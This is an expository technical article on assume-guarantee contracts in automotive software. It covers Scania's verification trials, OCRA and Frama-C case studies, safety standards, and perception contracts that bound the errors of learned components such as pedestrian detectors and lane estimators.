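As the engineer types, the tool also suggests variables and marks which ones the requirement may mention. It rejects circular links but only warns about other problems, because specifications are often incomplete during development. The theorem about contract structures requires the lower requirements to imply the higher ones, but the tool cannot check this from free text.

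The trial showed that Scania's architecture descriptions were mostly informal, contained errors and did not match the actual system. The researchers therefore used programs to recover the architecture from the C code, where they found which functions use each variable, from a database of CAN messages, and from the system that lists the parts in each truck. The tool can then compare requirements with the truck as built. A warning means that the two disagree, but the mistake may be in either.

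The tool was sometimes slow because a single check can follow many links between databases. To speed it up, the researchers let it reuse stored data, which could occasionally cause a false warning when the data were out of date. They did not evaluate long-term use because few engineers were writing requirements this strictly.

### Refinement checks with Z3 and OCRA

If engineers write their requirements in a simple logical language, the tool can also check whether they have split a higher requirement correctly into lower ones. *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tool does this with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The split is wrong if the lower requirements can hold while the higher one fails. The tool can repeat the check for every truck configuration to which the higher requirement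 applies.

The researchers used it to break down a safety goal for Scania's dual-circuit steering into software requirements. Writing the formulas was the hardest part, because high-level requirements that had seemed simple turned out to be ambiguous. Immediate feedback helped the engineer see which change had caused a problem. The researchers even considered accepting some wrong results to make the checks faster.

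Engineers can use OCRA to check contracts that describe behaviour over time. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta introduced the tool in *OCRA*, and Bozzano and colleagues later extended it to generate fault trees. Engineers enter the components, their connections and their contracts in a readable form of temporal logic. OCRA turns the two checks on a split into formulas. A component with three parts produces four formulas, one for the guarantee of the whole and one for each part's assumptions. A model checker then tries to prove each formula or find a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates it.

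OCRA checks each split separately, so the method works well for systems with many levels. If the contracts describe continuous quantities and real time, no algorithm can settle every case, so OCRA can find errors but cannot always confirm that a correct split is correct. FBK, the Italian research institute that develops the tool, lists version 2.1.0 from July 2021 as the latest release. It added a new way of modelling time, which only some of the tool's commands support.

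### Three unstated assumptions behind an airbag

In *Making Implicit Safety Requirements Explicit*, Arts, Dorigatti and Tonetta applied OCRA to a simplified airbag system. A collision sensor continuously sends messages to the airbag controller over a connection that can lose or corrupt them. The software uses a protection mechanism from AUTOSAR, a standard for automotive software, in which the sender adds a counter, an identifier and a checksum to each message. The receiver can then recognise corrupted messages by the checksum and missing ones by a gap in the counter.

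The contract for the whole system guarantees that the airbag inflates after every collision and never without one. The refinement check failed until the researchers added three assumptions:

1. Two faults never occur in a row.
2. The receiver tolerates at least one lost message. If message 8 is lost after message 7, it must still accept message 9.
3. Once a collision has begun, the sensor keeps reporting it. Otherwise the only message about the collision could be the one that is lost.

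If any of the three is missing, OCRA produces a counterexample. An engineer who adds the AUTOSAR mechanism to a design may therefore believe the system tolerates all communication faults when it tolerates only some. Arts and colleagues argue that no system can tolerate every possible communication fault, and that the safety standards should define which faults to assume.

The contract also sets no time limit, a gap that the refinement check cannot reveal. It only requires the airbag to inflate at some point after a collision, so an airbag that inflates a minute later satisfies it. The airbag controller in the earlier example of failure modes had a limit of 5 milliseconds. Without such a limit, OCRA can prove the split correct even if the airbag inflates too late to be useful.

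OCRA proved that a model of the program that checks incoming messages satisfies its contract. A testing tool then used the same model to generate tests for the actual C code. A few hundred thousand tests, which took about an hour, covered every state of the model. This gives good reason to trust the code but does not prove it correct, because the C program may have states that the model lacks.

### Proving truck software correct

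To prove that a C program satisfies its contract, engineers write a smaller contract for each function. One function in a warning system, for example, raises or lowers a timer by one and keeps it between a minimum and a maximum. Its contract assumes that the minimum is below the maximum, and guarantees that the timer will have the correct new value and that nothing else in memory will change. A verification tool turns the code and the contract into logical statements called proof obligations, which other programs then try to prove.

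When one function calls another, the tool relies on the called function's contract instead of analyzing its code again. This saves a lot of time. When researchers at Scania replaced just a few calls with the called functions' code, some proofs did not finish within hours.

Nyberg and colleagues tried to verify the program that controls the dual-circuit steering. Of its 27 requirements, 14 specified outputs in terms of inputs and concerned only this program. The researchers proved 10 of these, ran out of time for the other 4, and found a possible contradiction between two requirements. Verifying the whole program took 165 seconds of computer time, but people had to do much more work. According to slides on the Frama-C website, about 1,400 lines of code needed about 700 lines of annotations.

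A second attempt, on a program that calculates torque losses, failed because the specification was too vague and the verification tool could not handle floating-point numbers, which computers use for decimal fractions.

The most recent trial was more successful. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues used Frama-C to verify two programs from Scania trucks. One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, and the other blocks two gearbox valves when an electric truck's motor could turn too fast.

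| | Steering fluid | Gearbox |
|---|---|---|
| Proof obligations proved | 80 of 80 | 86 of 86 |
| Time for the proofs | 8.4 s | 14.8 s |
| Work for one engineer | About 2 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| Violations of coding rules | 6 | 6 |

The last row refers to MISRA-C, a set of rules against error-prone ways of writing C. Code can satisfy its contracts and still break such rules. Both programs are small. The steering fluid program has 88 lines of code and 271 lines of contracts.

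The proofs rely on contracts for code outside the program, such as functions that read values from a shared database. They also assume that the truck's scheduler runs the program every 10 milliseconds. If the database delivered an old fluid level, the warning could come too late even though the program satisfied its contract.

Function contracts also miss some unwanted actions. Suppose a program is meant to switch off its own warning, but a typo makes it switch off another program's warning as well. If the contract covers only the program's own warning, the proof can still succeed. Amilon and colleagues therefore add a contract for the whole program, which lists the functions that other programs may call, the outside functions it may call, and the order of these calls. Writing one took about a day. Their checking tool found no violations in either truck program, but it cannot yet check the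 order of calls, so it could miss a program that sends a warning before setting up the signal for it.

All of this requires the source code, which a manufacturer may not have for a supplier's component. For such cases, Nyberg and colleagues tried a tool that sends inputs to a program and learns a model of how it responds. The tool checks the model against requirements in temporal logic, then tests any apparent violation on the real program. When the researchers inserted ten errors into the steering software, the tool missed two and Scania's existing tests missed three. One run took about seven hours.

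### Contracts and code from language models

Language models can help with both contracts and code, but mistakes in the two have different consequences. Amilon and colleagues treat contracts as trusted and code as untrusted, whether a person or a language model wrote it. In preliminary experiments, they gave two language models the specifications for the truck programs and obtained code that passed every check. If a mistake in such code violates a contract, the proof fails, so the mistake is relatively harmless. The verification tool also checks any extra annotations that a model may write to help it, so mistakes in those are relatively harmless too.

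A wrong contract is more dangerous. Suppose a language model turns the steering fluid requirement into a contract that wrongly calls for a warning when the level is *above* the threshold. If it then writes matching code, the tool will prove that the code satisfies the contract, but the driver will get no warning when the fluid runs low. An engineer can guard against this by testing the contract on cases with a known answer, such as an empty reservoir.

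*Beyond Postconditions* measured how useful contracts generated by language models are for finding bugs. Using these contracts, an automatic verifier found 14 real bugs in a collection of Python programs. Including preconditions greatly reduced false alarms, since a program need not work for inputs that its precondition excludes. But the programs were not automotive, so the result does not show how often a model would misread a requirement for a truck. Amilon and colleagues did not measure this either, because they wrote the contracts themselves.

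### How far industry has come

There is extensive research on contracts but little evidence that industry uses them. Okumus and colleagues found 1,221 records in three databases and selected 288 studies, of which 27 concerned the automotive industry and 42 aerospace. More than a third of the 288 studies proposed solutions that nobody had yet implemented or validated.

In the survey, only robotics and the category "others" included reports of practical experience, so there were none from the automotive industry. Only one study examined how contracts affect the development process, in a year-long experiment with 16 software teams. The survey appeared in 2025, but its search dates from July 2023, so it does not cover more recent trials. It also counts only publications, so it leaves out any company that uses contracts without publishing about them.

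Nyberg and colleagues give the most detailed account from a vehicle manufacturer. After six case studies in eight years, they wrote in 2018 that Scania had so far failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale. They list 25 factors that help or hinder adoption. The tools required expert knowledge, while most of Scania's developers had trained as mechanical or electrical engineers. Existing software did not follow the restrictions that verification tools need, and the many truck variants complicated the requirements. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for the higher integrity levels but does not require it, so managers had to justify the additional cost in other ways.

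Ease of use and performance often conflicted. In one case study, engineers checked the fuel display software with two model checkers. One worked directly with the block diagrams they used every day, but took almost four minutes for each of two simple requirements. The other was much faster, but the engineers first had to rebuild the software as an unfamiliar kind of model. Verification results can also be hard to understand, and *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) examined whether engineers at Bosch could understand them more easily.

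Poor requirements were a problem in all of Scania's case studies, and one program had no written requirements. The researchers often had to read the code to find out what a requirement meant. They acknowledge that they may therefore have verified the code against its existing behaviour rather than its intended behaviour. For example, the code might switch on a warning at 10 per cent when it should do so at 20 per cent. If an engineer completes a vague requirement with the figure from the code, the proof will still succeed.

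The 2026 trial shows that the effort for a small program can be modest, but not that contracts have become routine. Researchers wrote the contracts for programs that Scania's engineers had already developed, and could reuse some contracts from earlier work. Scania also develops an unusually large share of its software in-house. A manufacturer that buys more of its software would need its suppliers to provide the code or the proofs.

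Nyberg and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which companies want evidence that formal methods work before they invest in them, but the methods need that investment to work. They suggest starting with better tools and clearer requirements, then running pilot projects on new systems. They think working more rigorously could be worthwhile even if a company never uses formal verification.

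## What fails when a component is learned

A learned component gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In automated cars, a typical example is a neural network that detects objects in camera images. Its failures can be as dangerous as those of any other part. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing.

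### A draft contract for a pedestrian detector

An engineer can start with the same steps as for the level meter. The distances are invented.

| Step | The pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The network and the program that runs it, without the camera |
| Port variables | The image, as pixel values; a list of boxes that mark where pedestrians are in the image |
| Guarantee | The list contains a correct box for every visible pedestrian within 40 metres, and no other boxes. |
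| Assumptions | The camera works, its lens is clean, and visibility is at least 100 metres. |
| Who must fulfil them | The camera's supplier and the vehicle's owner; nobody controls the visibility |

The guarantee refers to pedestrians, who are outside the component, just as the level meter's guarantee refers to the tank. This form is sound, but there are difficulties with the guarantee's content.

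### No exact definition of a correct output

Engineers can check a fuel gauge with a dipstick, but they have no formula that determines from pixel values whether an image shows a pedestrian. If they had one, they could program it instead of training a network. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) note in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that researchers have no clear consensus on a formal definition of correctness for such algorithms.

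In practice, people label images by hand, so engineers know the correct output only for the labelled images, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits.

Engineers can still define parts of the requirement exactly. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example in which no box may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 50 pixels wide, the detector's box may be up to 55 pixels wide. But this sets only a maximum size, so a detector meets the requirement even if it never produces a box or its boxes cover only the pedestrian's left leg.

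Further requirements can close these two gaps, but others remain. Someone has to decide whether a person getting off a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and what the bounding box should contain when a parked car hides everything but a pedestrian's head. The AMLAS guidance uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what the explicit requirements cover, and describes a complete set of requirements as very hard to formalise. A perception contract narrows the task to specifying only how much error the controller can tolerate.

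### Assumptions that the component cannot check

The sensor reader in the truck's fuel gauge can check its own input, because a voltage outside the permitted range indicates a fault. The pedestrian detector receives only the image, with no separate input for visibility, and fog that hides a pedestrian can make the road look empty. Other sensors could measure rain or brightness, but they would need their own contracts.

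The detector also depends on the scene resembling the training data. This assumption is hard to write down because resemblance has no unit or threshold. A manufacturer can list conditions such as road types, speeds and daylight, but daylight includes many scenes that the training data lack. If the detector misses a person in a carnival costume at noon, it violates its contract even though every listed assumption holds.

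Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the vague assumption with one that a computer can check. Their method groups training inputs that are close together and have the same label. A verification tool then tries to prove that the network gives this label to every input *x* within a distance *r* of the group's centre *c*:

|*x* − *c*| < *r* → label(*x*) = label(*c*).

One verification tool was tested on a network that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. The network has only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The tool proved 177 input regions safe, 125 of them against every wrong output and 52 against particular wrong outputs. The more limited guarantee can be enough. For example, it may be acceptable for a car's network to mistake a green traffic light for yellow, as long as it never mistakes red for green.

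In Păsăreanu and colleagues' car example, the braking system's contract guarantees that the car stops within 3 seconds once the network reports a red light. For this contract and the network's to ensure that the car stops at red lights, every image of a red light must lie in one of the proven regions, and nobody can ensure that. One region for the drone network has a radius of 0.28, measured as the sum of the changes in its five normalised inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, making a 1000-by-600 image one brightness step lighter changes it by about 7,000 on the same measure. Regions for images would have to be far larger to cover even the change in light from a passing cloud.

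The assumption "daylight" describes real roads but supports no proof about the network. To get a proof, an engineer has to assume instead that the inputs lie within a region around known images, which may contain hardly any of the images that the camera will record.

### Evidence that holds for most samples

The definition of satisfaction, *A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*, allows no exceptions, so a detector that misses 10 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test under the assumed conditions does not satisfy the contract. Engineers cannot fix the misses by correcting a faulty line of code, as they might in a conventional program, and further training of the network may remove some misses while adding others.

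The definition no longer applies if the guarantee is weakened to a rate (for example, that the detector finds at least 99.9 per cent of pedestrians), because the sets *A*, *M* and *G* specify only which behaviours are possible, not how often they occur.

Confirming a low miss rate also takes many samples. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, engineers need about 3,000 independent samples without a single miss. Images of the same pedestrian taken within the same second are not independent, so they cannot be counted as separate samples.

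### Retraining changes behaviour everywhere

When a programmer corrects one function in a conventional program, the contracts of the other functions limit what needs rechecking. Training a neural network usually adjusts weights throughout it, and each weight can affect the output for almost any image. A new version can therefore be better on average and still fail on images that the old one handled correctly.

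Suppose the old version misses 10 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 8, including 6 that the old one detected. The detection rate has improved from 99.90 to 99.92 per cent, but the car has become more dangerous for those 6 people.

When a learned component is updated, the wording of its contract can stay the same, but the evidence that the old version met it does not carry over to the new one. Engineers may also have tuned other components to the old version's errors. If a tracking program was tuned for bounding boxes that flicker from frame to frame, a new detector with steadier but slightly shifted boxes could make tracking worse.

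### Systems trained end to end

A pedestrian detector is at least a separate component whose output people understand. Some driving systems replace detection, prediction and planning with a single network trained to turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Its layers exchange thousands of numbers that have no agreed meaning, such as "distance to the pedestrian". These numbers are poor port variables because nobody can state what their values should be.

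If a single network turns sensor data into a path, a contract can apply only to the network's input and output. Its guarantee would be close to the safety goal of the whole car, so there would be little left to split into smaller requirements. The entire network would also inherit the goal's ASIL, unless a redundant part could fulfil the requirement alone.

Developers can train such a network to also output a list of detected objects. This helps a contract only if the path depends on the list. Otherwise, the list could correctly include a pedestrian while the path leads straight through her. A conventional program could also check the finished path for obstacles, but it needs reliable information about where they are. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that traditional monitors of this kind often assume that perception is reliable.

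### Why rates do not compose as sets do

If two components always meet their guarantees, both guarantees always hold at the same time. If each component meets its guarantee only at a certain rate, how often both hold depends on whether the failures coincide. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and a pedestrian is always in view. If the guarantee that it detects the pedestrian holds in 99.9 per cent of frames, it fails in about 36 frames an hour. A single miss lasts a tenth of a second and may be harmless, so suppose that only three misses in a row are dangerous. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres during those three frames.

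If a detector misses a person in one frame in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is one in a billion. At 36,000 frames an hour, this happens about once in 28,000 hours. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If the detector misses someone in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, it will probably miss the same person a tenth of a second later. Suppose the probability of another miss after a miss is 90 per cent.

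| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a miss after a miss | 0.1% | 90% |
| Missed frames per hour | 36 | 36 |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1 frame | 10 frames |
| Runs of at least three misses | 1 in 28,000 hours | About 3 per hour |

Both detectors score 99.9 per cent, but dangerous runs are about 80,000 times as frequent in the second. In an extreme case, a detector could also score 99.9 per cent by finding 999 of 1,000 pedestrians in every frame where they appear and never finding the other one, if each is in view for equally long.

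For two components that both have to work, a simple bound needs no independence. Suppose a detector fails in at most a fraction *ε*₁ of frames and a tracking program in at most a fraction *ε*₂. Both work in at least

1 − *ε*₁ − *ε*₂

of the frames. With failure rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, that is 99.7 per cent. Independence would improve it only to 99.7002 per cent. Both rates have to refer to the same frames, however. A detector's rate from sunny test drives and a tracker's rate from a simulator do not add up to anything useful.

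Independence matters much more for redundant components, where one working component is enough. Without it, the best bound on the fraction of frames in which both fail is the smaller of *ε*₁ and *ε*₂. If two detectors each fail in 0.1 per cent of frames, the bound is still 0.1 per cent, because they may miss the same pedestrians, whereas with independence it would be one in a million. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to share some blind spots, so engineers have to examine this dependence before using them for ASIL decomposition.

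The problem affects any attempt to divide a failure rate among components. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reports that experts from China and the United States are jointly leading the development of a planned international standard. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says that automated driving is permitted one incident in 10,000 operating hours and that engineers have to distribute this allowance among AI subsystems in different scenarios. If every run of three misses caused an incident, the detector with independent misses would use about a third of the allowance, while the one with persistent misses would exceed it by a factor of about 29,000. A share of the allowance therefore means little unless it comes with a statement about how failures cluster.

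Engineers also need to work out what rate a component should have. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds that earlier reliability models start from test data for the component and do not address how to derive its requirements from the system's safety objectives.

### Stochastic contracts

A stochastic contract includes probabilities in its assumptions and guarantees. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, build such contracts from statements of the form

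*P*{*μ*(*v*) ≤ 0} ≥ *p*,

where *v* is a random quantity and *μ* a function of it. For instance, if *v* is the error of a distance measurement in metres and *μ*(*v*) = |*v*| − 1, the statement means that the error is at most 1 metre with a probability of at least *p*.

Each such statement is either true or false under a given probability model, so refinement works as before, and a tool can check it by optimisation. Li and colleagues demonstrate the approach on aircraft power systems, among other examples.

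The approach presupposes a probability space, which specifies the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It also needs a model of how the system responds to chance:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ).

The next state is a function *f* of the present state *x*ₖ, the control input *u*ₖ and a random disturbance *w*ₖ. Li and colleagues' algorithms require *f* to be linear in the state, and in one of their examples the disturbance is normally distributed.

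Suppose the error of a distance sensor is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The error is then at most 1 metre in 95.4 per cent of cases, so a guarantee with *p* = 0.95 holds. If fog doubles the standard deviation, the figure drops to 68.3 per cent and the guarantee fails. Engineers can measure the distribution for a simple sensor and measure it again in fog, but for a pedestrian detector they would need a distribution over all the streets, people and weather that the car will encounter. Nobody knows that distribution, and it changes when the car is sold in another country or clothing fashions change. A test set can provide an estimate, but the contract then depends on the test set being representative.

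The position of "always" in a requirement also matters. Li and colleagues' logic can express the requirement that, at every moment, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. This applies to each moment separately, so the detector with 36 misses an hour can meet it. The logic does not directly express the requirement that, with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the guarantee holds throughout an hour. If engineers know nothing about how misses are related, the simple bound shows that this second requirement is met only when the miss rate is at most 0.001 / 36,000 per frame, or about 1 in 36 million.

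Of the 288 studies on contracts that Okumus and colleagues selected for their survey, 23 dealt with uncertain or stochastic components and only 2 with learned ones. One checks the robustness of systems with neural networks in perception and control. The other assesses updated models against safety contracts, using lane keeping as an example. Work on learned components began to appear only in 2020, so the number of studies has probably grown since the survey's literature search.

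### Apollo on a Dutch highway

A safety assessment of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, shows how these obstacles affect a large system. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) documents the assessment of the perception system in version 7.0 for use on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a highway in the Netherlands. The assessors worked in five steps:

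1. They described the stretch of road and the conditions on it.
2. They analysed the hazards and set safety goals with risk levels.
3. They used fault trees to translate these into goals for individual components.
4. They derived safety requirements, with one list for traditional software and another for machine learning.
5. They looked for design decisions in Apollo's published material that fulfil each requirement.

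Apollo fulfilled 38 of the 58 requirements at the design level. It met every requirement for traditional software, and the 20 it failed were most of those specific to machine learning.

The result shows that the usual method of deriving component requirements from hazards is feasible for a system with learned parts. The difficulty came when the assessors looked for design decisions that would fulfil the requirements on those parts. The traditional parts could still be unsafe, because a suitable design decision can be badly implemented, and the learned parts could be safe if the developers took measures that they did not publish. The result also comes from only one system, Apollo, and version 7.0 is several years old.

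### What the standards ask for in December 2026

Three ISO documents apply to a learned pedestrian detector, depending on why it fails.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the danger | Malfunctions | Insufficient specification or performance | Both, in AI components |
| Example | A memory fault alters a weight in the network, and the detector misses a pedestrian. | The hardware and software run as designed, but the detector misses a pedestrian with an umbrella. | Either of these |
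| What it asks for | Development that is rigorous enough for the ASIL | Evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable | An argument, specific to the project, that the AI component is safe |
| Status | Second edition (2018) in force, third in draft | First edition (2022) in force, due for revision | First edition (2024) in force, due for revision |

According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the software part of ISO 26262 is based on the principle that enough rigour in development can reduce the remaining risk of software failure to an acceptable level. The prescribed steps still apply to the program that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends mainly on its training data. In the blog post *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected the third edition to adapt the software part to machine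 learning.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to assess the situation around the vehicle, such as emergency braking and automated driving. Manufacturers have to evaluate the remaining risk before they release the system, and the standard also includes activities for after release. A detector can meet every requirement of ISO 26262 and still be unacceptable under ISO 21448. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025.

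ISO/PAS 8800 is the only one of the three written specifically for AI. A publicly available specification, or PAS, is a preliminary form of standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts the other two standards to AI components. It concedes that AI has too many uses, and develops too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Engineers instead have to construct an argument for their own project. The document includes guidance on four tasks that correspond closely to the obstacles above:

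- defining the range of inputs for which the component has to work
- limiting the errors in its output, with suitable metrics and thresholds
- specifying, designing and checking the datasets
- retraining, validating and approving the model again after problems on the road

An engineer could write the input range as a contract's assumption and the error limits as its guarantee. One annex examines gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another deals with identifying software units within a neural network, a question that hardly arises for conventional code.

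A full international standard is at an early stage. ISO registered its first two parts as projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI. Later parts are to contain more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. Two technical reports have also been under way since June 2026. The project pages of DIN, the German standards body, list them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

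## Deriving how much perception error a controller can tolerate

Engineers can often calculate how wrong a network's output may be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, even though nobody can define exactly what the network must detect in an image. The calculation requires a model of the vehicle and its controller, but not of the images. Nautilus compares the idea to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the speed limit. A perception contract sets a similar bound on the network's error, within which the controller keeps the vehicle safe.

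### A car drifting from the centre of its lane

Suppose a network estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane. The true offset is *x*, and the estimate is *x* + *e*, where *e* is the error. At each time step, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, while wind and bumps add a disturbance *d* of at most 0.1 metres in either direction:

next offset = *x* − 0.5(*x* + *e*) + *d* = 0.5*x* − 0.5*e* + *d*.

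The car may be at most 0.5 metres from the centre. In the worst case, it is already 0.5 metres away, and the error and the disturbance both push it outwards. The next offset is then 0.25 + 0.5|*e*| + 0.1, which is at most 0.5 if

|*e*| ≤ 0.3 metres.

If the car starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and every error is within this limit, induction over the time steps shows that the car never leaves the permitted range. The limit is defined without reference to lane markings, shadows or pixels. A tester can check whether the network meets it by comparing the network's output with the true offset, measured with a precise positioning system.

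A single error limit for all offsets is stricter than necessary. The exact condition is |*x* − *e*| ≤ 0.8, which permits different errors at different offsets.

| True offset *x* | Permitted error *e* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m (left edge) | −0.3 to 1.3 m |
| 0 m (centre) | −0.8 to 0.8 m |
| −0.5 m (right edge) | −1.3 to 0.3 m |

At the left edge, the network may overestimate the offset by up to 1.3 metres. The car then steers back too far, but ends up no more than 0.5 metres to the right. If the network underestimates the offset by more than 0.3 metres, the car may correct too little and leave the range.

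### If 98 per cent of test images meet the limit

Suppose the error is within 0.3 metres for 98 per cent of test images. The proof does not apply, because it holds only if every error is within the limit. At 10 images a second, the network's error would exceed the limit about once every 5 seconds. If these errors were independent, the chance of driving for 10 seconds without exceeding the limit would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

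An error beyond the limit does not always endanger the car. If the car is in the centre and the error is −0.6 metres, the next offset is at most 0.4 metres. But if the same error occurs again, the offset can reach 0.6 metres. Safety therefore depends on how large the remaining 2 per cent of errors are and, as with missed pedestrians, on whether they cluster. If they all come from images with a low sun, almost every image on an evening drive west could exceed the limit. Engineers could then exclude a low sun from the permitted conditions, and the limit might hold for all the remaining test images.

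### Perception contracts learned from images

A real vehicle has more variables than the example, and the exact condition on the error can be too complicated to write down. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, therefore look for a simpler condition that still covers the errors a particular network makes. They start with an invariant, a property that keeps the vehicle safe if it holds at every step. The contract is a set of pairs, each consisting of a true value and an estimate, for which the controller's response preserves the invariant. The method, developed at the University of Illinois, has three steps:

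1. Run the network on images for which the true values are known, and keep the pairs that preserve the invariant.
2. Learn a decision tree that includes all these pairs and excludes every known counterexample.
3. Use a solver to search for a pair that the tree allows but that breaks the invariant. If the solver finds one, add it to the counterexamples and return to step 2.

The researchers tried this on a small electric car that follows a 4-metre lane and on a farm robot that drives between rows of corn 0.76 metres apart. They divided the possible positions and headings into regions and learned a contract for each.

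| | Car | Farm robot |
|---|---|---|
| Images used for learning | 24,144 | 7,733 |
| Contracts found for regions where every image preserved the invariant | 30 of 30 | 14 of 14 |
| Contracts found for the other regions | 10 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| Simulated test drives | 800 of 20 s | 400 of 10 s |
| Test pairs classified correctly, regions in the second row | 99.89% | 100% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, regions in the third row | 88.57% | 99.49% |

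The car's region counts are for speeds between 2.5 and 3.0 metres per second. For a constant speed, the paper's text also gives 30 of 30 regions, but its results table gives 26.

The percentages measure how often a contract correctly distinguishes safe estimates from unsafe ones, not how often the network is right. In 10 of the car's 40 regions, some of the network's errors broke the invariant, typically when the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards. The contracts for these regions cover only the harmless errors, so the car as a whole is not safe.

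The invariant at first required the car to get no further from the centre line and the correct heading at any step. Close to the line, even a tiny error in the network's estimate can place the car on the wrong side, so that it steers away from the line. Under this rule, 18 regions contained unsafe images. Astorga and colleagues therefore allowed small deviations, which still keep the car in its lane.

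One contract covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. If the position and heading errors add up to less than 0.163 (in metres and radians), the heading estimate may be off by up to 0.132 radians, or 7.6 degrees, in the direction that steers the car outwards. There is no limit in the other direction. As in the lane example, an error that makes the car return too sharply does less harm.

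Contracts can also reveal errors that a test drive would miss. In one image, the network detected only two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car in the right-hand lane appeared to be in the left one. The resulting steering preserved the invariant only at low speed, but the estimate violates the contract at any test speed.

The main theorem shows that the vehicle is safe if its perception meets the contract in every state it can reach and the model covers everything the real vehicle and road can do. Tests can support these two conditions but cannot prove them, and all the tests here were run in simulation. The first condition also requires that errors on unseen images stay within the contract. In some cases, the check of the contract was itself incomplete. The solver returned only false counterexamples, and the researchers accepted the contract while acknowledging that this does not prove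 it correct.

### Cruise control in fog and rain

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested a related method on simulated road traffic in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. The paper appeared in September 2026, but the work was online by 2024. In the simulation, a car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front, using one network to detect vehicles and another to detect lanes. The 54 scenarios combine three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them with fog or rain.

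| Perception | Safe scenarios |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 54 of 54 |
| Networks alone | 9 of 54, all in clear weather |
| Networks with correction | 42 of 54 |

The correction uses a contract in reverse. It estimates which true states could have produced the network's output, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. A theorem guarantees safety if the true state is always among these candidates. In tests on new data, the true state was among them 91.2 per cent of the time, and Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when it was not. The correction lengthened successful drives by only 2.8 per cent on average, so the car did not stay safe by constantly braking.

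### Finding the conditions in which a controller works

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) aims for stability, meaning that the vehicle returns towards its intended path after a deviation. In the lane example, the offset shrinks whenever it is larger than |*e*| + 0.2 metres. So if the error is at most 0.1 metres, a car that starts outside the band of 0.3 metres on either side of the centre will approach that band.

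To prove stability, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a measure of deviation that must keep decreasing until the vehicle is close enough to its path. A Lyapunov perception contract gives a range of estimates for each true state. The range must contain everything the network might output under the permitted conditions, and the function must decrease for every estimate in it. The algorithm finds the contract and the conditions together:

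1. It samples states and conditions, runs the network, and fits a range that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
2. It checks whether the Lyapunov function decreases for every estimate in the range.
3. If not, it removes some of the conditions and starts again.

The example is an aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. Its deviation from its path must fall below 3.6 metres. The method found suitable conditions for simulated images with varying lighting and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

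A forerunner of the method shows how such a contract performs in tests. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, required the aircraft to stay within a narrowing corridor. They wanted the range to contain at least 90 per cent of estimates, with 99.9 per cent confidence. For a confidence of 1 − *δ* and a margin *ε*, the number of samples needed is

*n* = −ln *δ* / (2*ε*²).

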